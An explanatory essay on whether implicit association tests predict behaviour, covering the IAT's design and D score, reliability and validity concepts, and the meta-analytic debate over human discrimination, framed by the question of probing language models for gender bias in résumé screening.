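# Do implicit association tests of language models predict their behavior?

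## What is an implicit association test, and what would it mean for one to predict behavior?

An implicit association test (IAT) is a sorting task used to infer how strongly a person links two ideas, such as men and careers, from how fast they sort words when both ideas share a response key. Psychologists published the first one in 1998 and have long argued about whether the scores predict who will discriminate. Researchers now give adapted versions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and often treat a stereotyped score as a warning of biased decisions. In doing so, they assume that the scores are linked to decisions, which requires separate evidence.

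Suppose a company wants a language model to screen job applicants and looks up the research on gender bias. *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences* (Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan, 2025) describes two papers the company would find. In one, models consistently pair men's names with surgeon and women's names with nurse. In the other, a model gives equivalent scores to men's and women's résumés of comparable quality. The papers' different methods might explain the conflicting results, but *Bias Transmission in Large Language Models* (Morehouse, Pan and colleagues, 2024) found both patterns in GPT-4 alone. The model strongly associated gender with occupation, yet it gave equal ratings to men's and women's writing and drafted equally strong cover letters for both.

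*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), an audit of résumé screening by thirteen models, found no gender gap distinguishable from zero in two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini (0.11 percentage points) and Gemini-2.5-flash (−0.03). GPT-3.5-turbo approved men 1.92 points more often than women and was the only one of the thirteen found to favor men. Claude 3 Haiku approved women 5.80 points more often than men.

For screening résumés like the ones in these studies, the company should trust the résumé result, because it measures that behavior directly. But the model may also write job advertisements, draft references or advise managers about their staff, and as Morehouse and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper, nobody can test every use of a general-purpose tool. A short association test is attractive because it might stand in for the missing tests. It can do so only if its scores predict behavior, and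 "predict" can mean several things.

### How the test works

*Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* (Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz, 1998) introduced the implicit association test (IAT) with a thought experiment. A person says "hello" to men's faces and names, and "goodbye" to women's faces and names. This is easy, even at speed. The person then says "hello" to men's faces and women's names, and "goodbye" to women's faces and men's names. Most people would slow down or make mistakes on this second task, because they already associate men's faces with men's names and the new rule requires a different response to each. The extra time measures how strong that association is.

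A gender–career IAT applies the same trick to a stereotype. Its categories are men and women, career and family. One word at a time appears on a screen (*John*, say, or *Emily*, *salary*, *children*) and the person presses a left or a right key to sort it. Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021), in *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, set out the standard sequence of seven blocks, 190 trials in all. For gender and career it runs like this:

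| Block | Trials | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | men | women |
| 2 | 20 | career | family |
| 3 | 20 | men, career | women, family |
| 4 | 40 | men, career | women, family |
| 5 | 30 | women | men |
| 6 | 20 | women, career | men, family |
| 7 | 40 | women, career | men, family |

In blocks 1 and 2, the person learns the keys. Blocks 3 and 4 are congruent, which means the shared keys fit the stereotype. Names alternate with career and family words, so the person has to keep both sorting rules in mind. Block 5 swaps the sides for men and women, with ten extra trials to weaken the earlier habit. Blocks 6 and 7 are incongruent, with women sharing a key with career. After a wrong press, the clock keeps running until the person presses the right key, so mistakes add to the recorded time. Usually, half of the participants get the incongruent pairing first, because whichever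 pairing comes first tends to interfere with the other.

The usual way to turn these times into a number is the D score, which Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003), in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, introduced. The researcher sets aside blocks 1, 2 and 5 and deletes any response slower than 10 seconds. Anyone who answered more than a tenth of the remaining trials in under 300 milliseconds drops out of the data altogether, because people that fast are hitting keys without caring which. Write M for the average response time in a block, and SD for the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of all the times in two blocks taken together. Then:

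D = ½ × [ (M₆ − M₃) / SD₃,₆ + (M₇ − M₄) / SD₄,₇ ]

A woman might average 800 milliseconds in block 3 and 920 in block 6, with a standard deviation of 300, which makes the first fraction 120/300, or 0.40. If practice speeds her up to 700 in block 4 and 790 in block 7, with a standard deviation of 250, the second fraction is 90/250, or 0.36. Her D score is the average of the two, 0.38. That is close to the average of 0.39 that Lane, Banaji and colleagues (2007) report in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test* for 83,084 gender–career tests taken by visitors to public websites.

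Dividing by the spread of a person's response times matters because people who are slow at everything tend to have larger gaps in milliseconds, whatever their associations. If the score were the raw gap, older people would look more biased just because they are slower. Slow responders' times also usually vary more, so the division removes much of this distortion.

A D score is always a comparison. A score of 0.38 could reflect a link between men and career, a link between women and family, or both, and Lane and colleagues advise against trying to separate the two. Researchers also disagree about which score indicates no preference. Some critics put the neutral point of the race IAT above zero and conclude that the test overstates the share of people with an implicit preference for White people by about 30 percent. Greenwald and colleagues respond with an analysis of 36 studies that puts the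 neutral point almost exactly at zero. An automatic preference also differs from prejudice in the ordinary sense of approving of hostile attitudes or discrimination, a distinction the inventors of the D score drew in 2003.

### Why not just ask?

The alternative is an *explicit measure*, a direct question about attitudes or beliefs. For example, in 1998 Greenwald and colleagues asked people to mark how warmly they felt toward something on a drawing of a thermometer numbered from 0 to 99.

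When asked directly about their attitudes, people can give the answer that sounds best. In figures that Morehouse and colleagues cite, 62 percent of White respondents report liking White and Black people equally. Some of them surely do, but their questionnaire answers look the same as those of people who are just being polite. People may also not know their own associations well enough to report them. The IAT was an attempt to avoid both problems by having people sort words quickly instead of stating an opinion. In the third of the 1998 experiments, White participants who described themselves as unprejudiced still sorted faster when pleasant words shared a key with typically White names than when they shared one with typically Black names.

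Greenwald and colleagues' 2021 guidelines say that "implicit" is safest as a description of a method that measures something indirectly, and not as a synonym for "unconscious". They advise against concluding that the IAT measures unconscious attitudes and that questionnaires collect only excuses. A test of a language model can also be implicit in this sense. The researcher has the model match words to groups without asking for its opinion of either group, and does not use response times.

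### What prediction requires

The *criterion* is the behavior that a tester wants to predict. It can be small and physical, such as how far from a Black person someone chooses to sit, or it can be a decision with consequences, such as whom to hire. *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues) describes a field study in Sweden that compared human resources managers' scores on a body-weight IAT with discrimination in their hiring.

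Researchers usually measure how well a test predicts behavior with the *correlation*, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and expresses how closely two quantities rise and fall together, as height and weight do. Its square is the share of *variance explained*, or how much of the variation in one quantity goes along with variation in the other. An r of 0.274 explains about 7.5 percent of the variance, since 0.274 × 0.274 is about 0.075. At that correlation, if test scores and behavior both follow a bell curve, about 59 percent of people in the upper half on the test will also be in the upper half on the behavior, compared with 50 percent for a useless test. Brownstein, Madva and Gawronski (2018), in *Understanding Implicit Bias*, put the average correlations between implicit measures and behavior at roughly 0.14 to 0.28, so 0.274 is near the top of that range.

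*Reliability* is the degree to which a test gives the same score when someone repeats it. A bathroom scale that shows 60 kilograms and a minute later 70 is unreliable. When people take an IAT twice, their two scores correlate at 0.50 on average, across 58 studies. Greenwald and colleagues consider that adequate for comparing groups, where individual errors cancel out, but too low for judging one person from a single test. They recommend repeating the test, as doctors do with blood pressure readings. In one data set, the average of eight IATs reached a reliability of 0.89. Noise in a test also makes real relationships look weaker. If the underlying correlation with some behavior were 0.40 and the test had a reliability of 0.50, the observed correlation would be only about 0.28 (0.40 times the square root of 0.50), even with a perfect record of the behavior.

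*Predictive validity* is the degree to which scores predict the criterion. A body-weight IAT has some predictive validity if managers with higher scores later invite fewer obese applicants to interviews. *Incremental validity*, a stricter standard, is how much a test improves prediction beyond other available measures. If asking managers directly about their attitudes would identify the same ones, the IAT adds nothing. Kurdi and colleagues found that, averaged over many studies of people, implicit and explicit measures each added a little to prediction beyond the other. Incremental validity is harder to achieve with language models because the other available measure is often the behavior itself. Researchers can have a model judge ten thousand matched résumés in an afternoon, which would be impractical with a human manager.

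A measure also predicts behavior better when both concern the same target at the same level of generality. The psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein set out this idea, now called the *correspondence principle*, in 1977. Brownstein and colleagues note that general concern for the environment predicts recycling poorly, while attitudes to recycling predict it better. Morehouse and colleagues give an example from research on race, in which people judged a case of workplace discrimination over a Black employee's hair. Their implicit attitudes to Afrocentric hair texture predicted their responses better than their general attitudes to Black people did.

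The principle suggests one explanation for the opening puzzle. Matching "surgeon" to John or Emily involves comparing two names without any other information, while scoring a résumé involves judging one candidate with a page of qualifications. The tasks differ in target and in generality, so a weak link between them is unsurprising. Developers' training could also have changed how models treat applicants without changing their word associations. The two explanations have different consequences for a use that nobody has tested yet.

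### Four claims that sound alike

Someone who writes that an implicit test "predicts bias" may be making any of four claims, and they need different evidence.

In the weakest sense of prediction, a group of people or models shows a bias on average in both the test and its behavior. For example, the group associates men with careers and also favors men in some decision. Two averages are enough to establish this.

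A second claim is that scores track decisions case by case. A researcher could test this in a language model by giving it the association test and then asking for a hiring decision in each of hundreds of conversations, and checking whether the conversations with the most stereotyped word pairings also end in the most stereotyped decisions.

A company choosing between two models needs to know whether the one with the higher score discriminates more. Critics of the human test object most strongly to the same claim about people, that individuals with higher scores discriminate more. Brownstein and colleagues quote one group's 2013 conclusion that the IAT provides "little insight into who will discriminate against whom".

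The last claim is that changing a model's score on the test changes its behavior. Only an experiment can support this claim, which a developer relies on when retraining a model until it stops matching "surgeon" with "John."

Averages can agree while rankings do not, and the web data that Lane and colleagues summarize contain a case. On the gender–career IAT, visitors averaged 1.10 standard deviations away from neutral, in the stereotyped direction. When they answered direct questions about the same stereotype, they averaged 0.89. Both effects are large, and they point the same way. Yet the correlation between the two measures was only 0.16, so that a person's IAT score explained less than 3 percent of the variation in what people reported. Self-report is not behavior, but the same thing can happen with behavior. Here are five imaginary models:

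| Model | Association score | Hiring gap in favor of men (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 5 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 |
| C | 0.4 | 3 |
| D | 0.5 | 4 |
| E | 0.6 | 4 |
| Average | 0.4 | 3.6 |

All five models associate men with careers and favor men, so a paper reporting the averages would correctly find bias on both measures. But the correlation between the two columns is exactly zero, and a company that picked the model with the lowest association score would choose A, which is the worst of the five for women who apply.

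The table is also compatible with word pairings predicting recommendations within each model. Model A might favor men more in conversations where its word pairings are more stereotyped than usual, and the same might be true of B, while the difference between A and B has another cause, such as how much weight each gives to a break in employment. Even if the hiring gaps had risen steadily with the scores, lowering a model's score might not reduce its hiring gap. The same training text might have produced both the word pairings and the hiring recommendations, and retraining aimed at the pairings could leave the recommendations unchanged.

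## How well do implicit tests predict discrimination by people?

Research on people has mostly tested whether individuals with higher IAT scores discriminate more than those with lower scores. On average they do, but the relationship is weak. The largest review of IAT studies on how people treat members of social groups found a correlation of about 0.10. At that correlation, about 53 percent of people in the upper half on the test would also be in the upper half on discrimination, compared with 50 percent by chance. Results differ widely between studies, and psychologists have argued for years about which studies to count.

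### A famous study and its reanalysis

In 2001 the psychologists Allen McConnell and Jill Leibold published perhaps the most cited study of the IAT and behavior. Forty-one White undergraduates came to a laboratory thinking the study was about word perception. A White woman asked each student four scripted questions and told a scripted joke. The student then filled in questionnaires about race and took a race IAT. Meanwhile, a Black woman took over as experimenter. After the test, she asked the student seven scripted questions and told a joke. A hidden camera recorded both conversations.

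Two judges watched the tapes and rated sixteen features of each student's behavior, including friendliness, smiling and seating distance. McConnell and Leibold combined the ratings of friendliness, abruptness and comfort into one score for each conversation, then calculated the difference between each student's two scores. This difference correlated with the IAT at 0.34, meaning that students with a stronger implicit preference for White people tended to have relatively better conversations with the White experimenter. Legal scholars cited the result in arguing that discrimination law should account for implicit bias.

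Blanton, Jaccard and colleagues (2009) reanalyzed the data in *Strong Claims and Weak Evidence*. One participant was 50 years old, while the others were around 19. Her IAT score was far above average, and the study predated the D score's correction for slow responders. They found a correlation of 0.32 with her in the data and 0.24 without her. The lower correlation was no longer statistically significant. If IAT scores and behavior were unrelated, chance would still produce a correlation at least that large about 13 percent of the time. The judges also disagreed. One judge's ratings correlated with the IAT at 0.38 and the other's at only 0.19.

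Thirty-seven of the 41 students had IAT scores in the pro-White direction, yet more than 70 percent of the students behaved more warmly toward the Black experimenter. Readers of the original paper could not have known this, because McConnell and Leibold had rescaled each experimenter's ratings to average zero. On the original scale, the students with the highest IAT scores treated the two women about equally, and those with lower scores favored the Black woman.

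McConnell and Leibold (2009), in *Weak criticisms and selective evidence*, replied that they had no good reason to drop the older participant and that their conclusions held without her. They also defended the judges' ratings and objected that both measures are relative, so a behavior score of zero need not mean equal treatment. The objection about zero is reasonable, because the Black experimenter always came second, when students had settled in but had also just spent ten minutes on a test about race, and she asked more questions. The second conversation might have gone differently whoever led it. But the same objection means the study can't be used as evidence that White students, as a group, treat Black people worse. It can only show how students rank relative to one another.

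A study of 41 people cannot show much, even about ranking. The 95 percent confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true correlations compatible with the data, runs from 0.01 to 0.57 with the older participant and from −0.08 to 0.51 without her. These ranges are nearly the same, and both include almost no relationship and a strong one. The estimate was imprecise even with her included, which matters more than the loss of statistical significance when she is removed.

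Blanton and colleagues also reanalyzed a 2005 experiment in which Jonathan Ziegert and Paul Hanges used a race IAT to predict ratings of hypothetical job candidates. In the reanalysis, the test improved prediction only slightly. Ziegert and Hanges replied in *Strong Rebuttal for Weak Criticisms* (2009) that the relationship held after they removed outliers. Blanton and colleagues had asked for data from eight studies, but the data from three were unavailable. In their rejoinder, *Transparency should trump trust* (2009), they called the evidence "too fragile" for the strong claims that others had based on it and urged researchers to open their raw data to scrutiny.

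### The 2009 estimate

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies, so it can be far more precise than any one of them. *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test: III* (Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues, 2009) was the first meta-analysis of the IAT and behavior. It covered 122 research reports, with 184 separate samples and 14,900 people. The IAT's average correlation with the measures it was used to predict was 0.274. In the 156 samples that also had a self-report measure, self-report had a higher average correlation, 0.361, but its correlations varied much more from sample to sample.

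The figure of 0.274 is easy to misread because most of the nine areas it covers have nothing to do with discrimination. These include consumer choices, political preferences, personality, alcohol and drug use, psychological health and close relationships. A person's associations with two soft drinks may predict which one they buy, but that isn't evidence about how they treat job applicants.

In seven of the nine areas, self-report correlated with the criteria more strongly than the IAT did. The exceptions were behavior between Black and White people and behavior toward other groups, such as ethnic minorities and older people. Across the 32 Black–White samples, the average correlation was 0.236 for the IAT and 0.117 for self-report, which was the strongest evidence in the IAT's favor. Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues suggested that people had disguised their views on a sensitive subject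 when reporting them.

### Race and ethnicity alone

Four years later, Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2013) reexamined this part of the evidence in *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*. Several of them had worked on the 2009 reanalysis. They gathered 46 reports with 86 samples, including newer studies. When a study had measured several behaviors, the 2009 team had averaged its correlations into one. Oswald and colleagues kept them separate, which let them compare different kinds of behavior, and adjusted for correlations that came from the same people.

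The IAT's average correlation was 0.14, and self-report's was 0.12. For race alone the figures were 0.15 and 0.10, and for ethnicity 0.12 and 0.15. The IAT's advantage on race had almost disappeared. Oswald and colleagues also sorted the criteria into six kinds:

| Criterion | Example | IAT | Self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal behavior | choosing a partner for a task | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Person perception | rating someone's academic ability | 0.13 | 0.11 |
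| Policy preference | supporting or opposing affirmative action | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Microbehavior | body posture during a conversation | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Response time | reaction speed in a simulated shooting task | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Brain activity | scans taken while processing information about a person | 0.42 | 0.34 |

The correlations with brain activity are the highest but the least useful, because a difference in a brain scan does no harm unless it leads to a difference in behavior. Oswald and colleagues also noted that published imaging studies leave out null results, which inflates the average. The self-report figure in that row comes from only two correlations. The response-time figures also come from only a few correlations, and some of the relationship may be due to the similarity of the tasks, since the IAT itself measures response times.

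The average correlation for microbehavior was only 0.07 across 96 correlations, with a confidence interval that included zero. This is more surprising because, according to many theories, implicit bias should show most in small, spontaneous acts that people do not think to control, such as a posture or a facial expression. McConnell and Leibold had looked for it in such acts.

Oswald and colleagues also found that attitude IATs, which pair groups with good and bad, predicted judgments of people better than stereotype IATs, which pair groups with traits. The averages were 0.16 for attitude tests and 0.03 for stereotype tests, although researchers had used stereotype tests much less often. Oswald and colleagues had expected the opposite, since a judgment of ability seems closer to a stereotype than to a general liking.

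Results also varied a lot within these categories. Oswald and colleagues estimated that the true correlation varies between settings, with an average of 0.14 and a standard deviation of 0.17. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, nine in ten lie between about −0.14 and 0.42, so in some settings people with higher IAT scores would discriminate slightly less.

### Which correlations belong in the average?

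For race, the estimated correlation fell from 0.236 to 0.15 in four years. *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek, 2015) attributed most of the difference to the rules for which correlations to include.

The 2009 team counted a correlation only when there was a reason to expect one. They expected attitudes to a group to predict how people treat its members, and a stereotype to predict judgments that fit it. They also counted other correlations if the researchers who ran the study had explained why they expected them. Oswald and colleagues instead counted any correlation in which the criterion "arguably measured some form of discrimination."

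A 2006 study by David Amodio and Patricia Devine shows how the two rules differ. They used one IAT for general racial preference and another for a stereotype linking Black people with athletics and White people with academics. Both rules include the correlation between the stereotype test and judgments of a Black person's academic involvement. The 2009 team had no theoretical reason to expect the general preference test to correlate with those judgments, so only the broader rule includes that correlation.

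The broader rule also included 33 correlations between a Black–White IAT and behavior toward, or judgments of, a White person. In one study, Kurt Hugenberg and Galen Bodenhausen timed how quickly people noticed a face changing from hostile to friendly. They expected more prejudiced people to be slower with Black faces but not with White ones, and they did not report the correlation for White faces. Twenty of the 33 correlations were missing from the original reports, so Oswald and colleagues got them from the researchers or from supplements. The 33 correlations averaged −0.02.

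Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek then recalculated the average, starting with 293 correlations from the 2013 data, which averaged 0.132. They removed 52 that did not fit the 2009 rule, which averaged 0.025. They also removed 38 from studies that both reviews included but handled differently, partly because Oswald and colleagues had split some samples into subgroups. These 38 averaged 0.070, while the 2009 team's versions had averaged 0.143. After they removed a few correlations based on facial movements, 195 remained, with an average of 0.177. The 131 of these that came from Black–White tests averaged 0.204, close to the 2009 figure of 0.236.

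Both rules are defensible for different purposes. To find out whether the IAT measures anything real, it makes sense to look where theory predicts a relationship. The broader average is a better guide for someone deciding whether to rely on the test in a new setting, because they may not know in advance which relationships to expect.

The narrower rule has two weaknesses. First, Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek conceded that researchers have no strong theoretical basis for expecting no correlation when the target is White. A race IAT score depends on associations with White people as much as on associations with Black people, and favoring one's own group can also produce discrimination. Second, the rule relies partly on the expectations researchers stated in their papers. Researchers write their papers after seeing the results, and those who found no correlation have less reason to explain why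 there should have been one.

The disputed correlations fall in a narrow range. A correlation of 0.132 explains 1.7 percent of the variance in the criterion, and one of 0.204 explains 4.2 percent. In their reply, *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, the 2013 team similarly argued that every analysis so far had found weak prediction, whatever the coding. They also corrected an error by Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek that they said had obscured a key contribution of the 2013 review. The two sides still disagreed about how much a small correlation matters when it affects many people.

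### Do better studies find stronger relationships?

Kurdi and colleagues, including Greenwald and Banaji, published a much larger meta-analysis in 2019. They screened nearly 4,000 reports and used 217, with 36,071 participants. Their review covered race and ethnicity as well as gender, age, sexual orientation and illness. They deliberately set broad inclusion criteria, and even admitted a study that used a race IAT to predict tobacco use. When a report lacked the numbers they needed, they contacted its authors, and 134 of 183 sent results or data.

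The average correlation between the IAT and behavior was 0.10, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.11. Self-reported attitudes correlated with behavior at 0.15 on average, and self-reported stereotypes at 0.08. After correction for measurement error, implicit measures contributed 0.14 beyond explicit ones, and explicit measures 0.11 beyond implicit ones. These corrected figures are tentative because only 20 percent of the studies reported the reliability of the implicit measure, and the rest of the reliabilities had to be estimated with a statistical model.

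Correlations were, if anything, stronger in unpublished studies (0.15) than in published ones (0.09), so there was little sign that researchers had withheld disappointing results. The average correlation was similar in laboratories (0.10), online (0.09) and in real-world settings (0.09). This is some evidence that the effect is not limited to laboratories, though relatively few studies took place outside them.

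As in 2013, the correlations varied widely around the average. Kurdi and colleagues estimated that 90 percent of true correlations lie between −0.14 and 0.32, and they warned that any single figure would be misleading. The target group and the degree to which people could control the behavior explained little of this variation, but the design of the studies explained more.

Correlations were higher when a study compared the treatment of two groups, such as donations to a Black and a White student organization, than when it measured the treatment of one group. This makes sense, because the IAT is itself a comparison. Correlations were also higher when the researchers had set out to study the link between the test and behavior, when they used the standard IAT instead of a variant, and when the test's two attributes were true opposites (such as fat and thin, rather than sad and angry). They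 may also have been higher when the test and the behavior corresponded closely.

Thirteen studies met all these conditions, and their average correlation was 0.37. When Kurdi and colleagues relaxed the conditions on opposites and comparisons, the average fell to 0.23. It fell to 0.13 when they also dropped the requirements for close correspondence and a standard test, and to 0.10 when they included every study. Six studies that did badly on all the conditions averaged 0.02.

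This pattern supports the view that poor studies have hidden a stronger relationship. But the 0.37 comes from few studies and has a confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.54. The team also combined the conditions after seeing which ones went with higher correlations in the same data. Two of the conditions are also doubtful. Researchers who find a correlation by chance may present it as the purpose of their study, as Kurdi and colleagues acknowledged. And correspondence had a clear effect when the coders knew the studies' results, but not when a coder was blind to them. The 0.37 is best treated as a prediction of what large, well-designed studies would find.

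Large studies were rare. The median sample had 40 people, too few to reliably detect a correlation below 0.43. Detecting a correlation of 0.10 with the usual level of confidence would require 782 people. Kurdi and colleagues wrote that many of the studies should never have been done, given the risk of wrong conclusions.

### Where the estimate stands now

Research since 2020 has used much larger samples. In *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures*, Axt, Buttrick and Feng (2023) compared the standard IAT with three other indirect tests, using data from more than 100,000 people on 250 outcomes in ten areas of relations between groups. The single-category IAT, which measures associations with one group at a time, predicted the outcomes best and had the greatest incremental validity.

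Kurdi and colleagues found the reverse, with the standard test predicting better than its variants (0.10 against 0.06). But they combined several variants and compared tests that different researchers had used to predict different things. Axt and colleagues compared specific tests within one large project, so their result is a better guide to choosing a test. The low correlations in earlier reviews may be partly due to reliance on the standard IAT.

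A meta-analysis of 1,108 studies, *Relative effects of implicit and explicit attitudes on behavior* (2025), covered all kinds of behavior. Implicit and explicit attitudes each had a small effect beyond the other, and the explicit effect was larger. The meta-analysis also tested many study features that might explain why results varied, but most of the variation remained unexplained.

*On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (2026) is the most informative recent study of racial discrimination. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers with opposing views agree on a test and run it together. The team included Gregory Mitchell and Philip Tetlock from the critics' 2013 meta-analysis and Eric Luis Uhlmann from the 2009 one. They gave 2,114 White Americans a set of indirect tests, questionnaires about race, and established laboratory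 tasks that measure discriminatory behavior. They then used a statistical model that separates what several measures have in common from the errors in each.

After the correction for error, self-report explained about 45 percent of the variance in behavior, and the indirect tests explained about 2.5 percent more. The 45 percent is not comparable with the raw correlations in the older reviews, where self-report explained only one or two percent. But those reviews may also have underrated questionnaires. Oswald and colleagues had found that almost none of the older IAT studies used questions that matched the behavior being predicted. Some, for example, used general feelings about a group to predict verdicts of guilt, when questions about criminality would have been more relevant.

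*Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025), a Replication Index blog post on the collaboration's results, points out that the 2.5 percent applies to an error-free quantity that nobody can observe directly. In the model, a combined implicit score predicts behavior with a coefficient of about 0.16. A single person's IAT score is noisier and predicts behavior less well. The post also objects that the tasks were only loosely connected to decisions in hospitals, hiring or policing. The collaborators agree that the next step is to study organizations where people are accountable for their decisions.

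The raw correlation between an individual's IAT score and discriminatory behavior is about 0.10, and somewhat higher after correction for measurement error. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek, who defend the IAT, warned that using it to identify people likely to discriminate would misclassify too many people.

Unless noted, the table gives average correlations with the criterion. About 90 percent of true correlations would fall within the ranges shown. The ranges for the 2013 and 2015 analyses assume that true correlations follow a bell curve.

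| Source | Evidence | Implicit tests | Self-report | Variation in the implicit results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues (2009), all behavior | 184 samples, 14,900 people | 0.274 | 0.361 | less than for self-report |
| The same, Black–White behavior | 32 samples | 0.236 | 0.117 | not statistically significant |
| Oswald and colleagues (2013), race and ethnicity | 86 samples | 0.14 | 0.12 | −0.14 to 0.42 |
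| Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015), the 2013 data under the 2009 rule | 60 samples | 0.177 | not recalculated | −0.01 to 0.37 |
| Kurdi and colleagues (2019), all social groups | 217 reports, 36,071 people | 0.10 | 0.15 (attitudes), 0.08 (stereotypes) | −0.14 to 0.32 |
| *Relative effects of implicit and explicit attitudes on behavior* (2025), all behavior | 1,108 studies | small effect beyond self-report | larger effect beyond implicit tests | high, mostly unexplained |
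| *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (2026) | 2,114 White Americans | 2.5% of variance beyond self-report | 45% of variance | single study |

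## Why do psychologists read the same weak correlations differently?

Both sides can accept a raw correlation of about 0.10 between IAT scores and discrimination and still disagree about its importance, partly because they compare it with different things. In their 2013 book *Blindspot*, Mahzarin Banaji and Anthony Greenwald wrote that a preference for White people on the race IAT "is now established as signaling discriminatory behavior". They added that implicit bias plausibly explains more of the discrimination behind Black disadvantage than explicit bias does. Mitchell and Tetlock (2017), in *Popularity as a Poor Proxy for Utility*, quote both claims and argue that the research cannot support them. A correlation of 0.10 is disappointing compared with those claims, but it isn't zero, and defenders of the test have reasons to think the raw figure understates what matters.

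### How much does measurement error hide?

Noise in the record of behavior weakens an observed correlation just as noise in the test does. Psychologists call this attenuation, and a formula gives its size:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the behavior measure)

Suppose people's associations really correlate at 0.30 with how they treat job applicants. If the IAT has a reliability of 0.50 and the measure of behavior has a reliability of 0.70, researchers would observe a correlation of about 0.18, which is 0.30 multiplied by the square root of 0.50 × 0.70. Measurement error would reduce the share of variance explained from 9 percent to about 3 percent without changing the underlying relationship.

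Dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities gives an estimate of the true correlation. With the same reliabilities, an observed 0.10 becomes 0.17. Many experiments record only one or two acts per person, such as a choice of seat, so the reliability of the behavior measure may be much lower than 0.70. If it were 0.30, the same 0.10 would become 0.26. A weak observed correlation is therefore compatible with a moderate link between associations and behavior.

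Ulrich Schimmack, a psychologist at the University of Toronto who writes the Replication Index blog, objects that such figures assume a perfectly reliable test, which nobody has. One example is Kurdi and colleagues' estimate that implicit measures contribute 0.14 beyond explicit ones. In his post *Reevaluating the Predictive Validity of the Race Implicit Association Test*, he used their data to estimate the contribution of the race IAT at its actual reliability, and got 0.08.

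Schimmack then ran his own meta-analysis of 60 published race IAT studies, using only the main result of each. The average correlation was 0.20, but smaller studies had larger correlations, which suggests that researchers had published the striking results and left out the others. Adjusting for this selective publication lowered the estimate to 0.11. The IAT's contribution beyond self-report was 0.07, or less than 1 percent of the variance, while self-report contributed about 0.17. The estimate depends on the version of the adjustment used, and another common version put the correlation at 0.01. Schimmack preferred the version that fitted the data better. Small studies may also get larger correlations for legitimate reasons, such as closer observation of each person.

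The corrected figure is the right one for a theory about whether associations influence behavior, but an employer who wants to use the test needs the uncorrected one. Repeating the test can narrow the gap between the two figures. In one data set, an average of eight IATs had a reliability of 0.89, which would raise the observed correlation in the example from 0.18 to 0.24. Researchers can give a language model the same test thousands of times, so they can reduce random error much further. But repetition removes only random error. If some people are better at switching between sorting rules, that skill will affect all eight of their scores and so their average.

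A person's score from taking the test once is very uncertain. Cummins and Hussey (2026), in *The individual-level precision of implicit measures*, estimated this uncertainty by repeatedly resampling each person's responses. On the race IAT, a D score of exactly 0 had a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.38 to 0.38. Project Implicit, which runs the public test website, used to describe scores from 0.35 as a moderate preference, so a person who scored 0 could have had a moderate preference in either direction. The IAT was still the most precise of the six implicit tests that Cummins and Hussey compared.

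Their intervals reflect only the noise within one sitting. An older formula also counts changes between sittings as error:

standard error of measurement = standard deviation of scores × √(1 − reliability)

On the gender–career IAT, the web averages imply a standard deviation of about 0.35. With a reliability of 0.50, the standard error is 0.25, and the 95 percent interval extends 0.49 above and below the score. A woman with a D score of 0.38 could have a long-run average anywhere from −0.11 to 0.87.

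### A separate attitude or a noisy version of the same one?

IAT scores correlate weakly with the attitudes people report. Many researchers took this as evidence that the test measures a separate, implicit attitude, but two poor measures of a single attitude would also correlate weakly. In one of Schimmack's models, a single attitude accounts for 34 percent of the variation in self-reports and 12 percent of the variation in race IAT scores. The two measures should then correlate at √(0.34 × 0.12), or 0.20, which is about what he found in studies of race.

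A second implicit test can help distinguish between the explanations. If implicit attitudes are distinct from self-reported ones, two implicit tests should correlate better with each other than with self-report. *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests* (Schimmack, 2021) gives the correlations from a large data set that included evaluative priming, a test in which people classify words as good or bad just after seeing, for example, a Black or a White face. The researcher measures whether the face speeds them up or slows them down.

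| Topic | Self-report and IAT | Self-report and priming | IAT and priming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Politics | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Self-esteem | 0.13 | −0.05 | 0.02 |

On every topic, the IAT correlates better with self-report than with priming. Schimmack reviewed several data sets of this kind in *The Implicit Association Test* (2021) and found little or no evidence that the IAT measures anything distinct. The figures for race are less clear than he suggests, because priming correlates better with the IAT (0.24) than with self-report (0.15), as it would if the two implicit tests had something in common.

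Michelangelo Vianello and Yoav Bar-Anan, whose data these were, replied with a statistical model of their own. In their model, implicit political attitudes predict past votes with a coefficient of 0.66 and explicit ones with 0.10, whereas in Schimmack's the coefficients are 0.11 and 0.71. The results can nearly reverse because the implicit and explicit factors correlate at about 0.9. They share 81 percent of their variance, so their separate effects have to be estimated from the small remainder, and modest changes in assumptions can shift most of the estimated effect from one factor to the other. Schimmack points out that his model is simpler and fits better, which is a reason to prefer it, but with so much overlap neither set of coefficients deserves much confidence.

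In *Can the Implicit Association Test Serve as a Valid Measure*, Kurdi, Ratliff and Cunningham (2021) argued instead that Schimmack's findings fit the way many researchers already thought about implicit attitudes. Much of thought happens automatically, and the IAT measures responses that people have little chance to control. A quick reaction and a considered answer could then be two expressions of the same attitude. Schimmack asks why anyone would use an IAT in that case, when questionnaires are cheaper.

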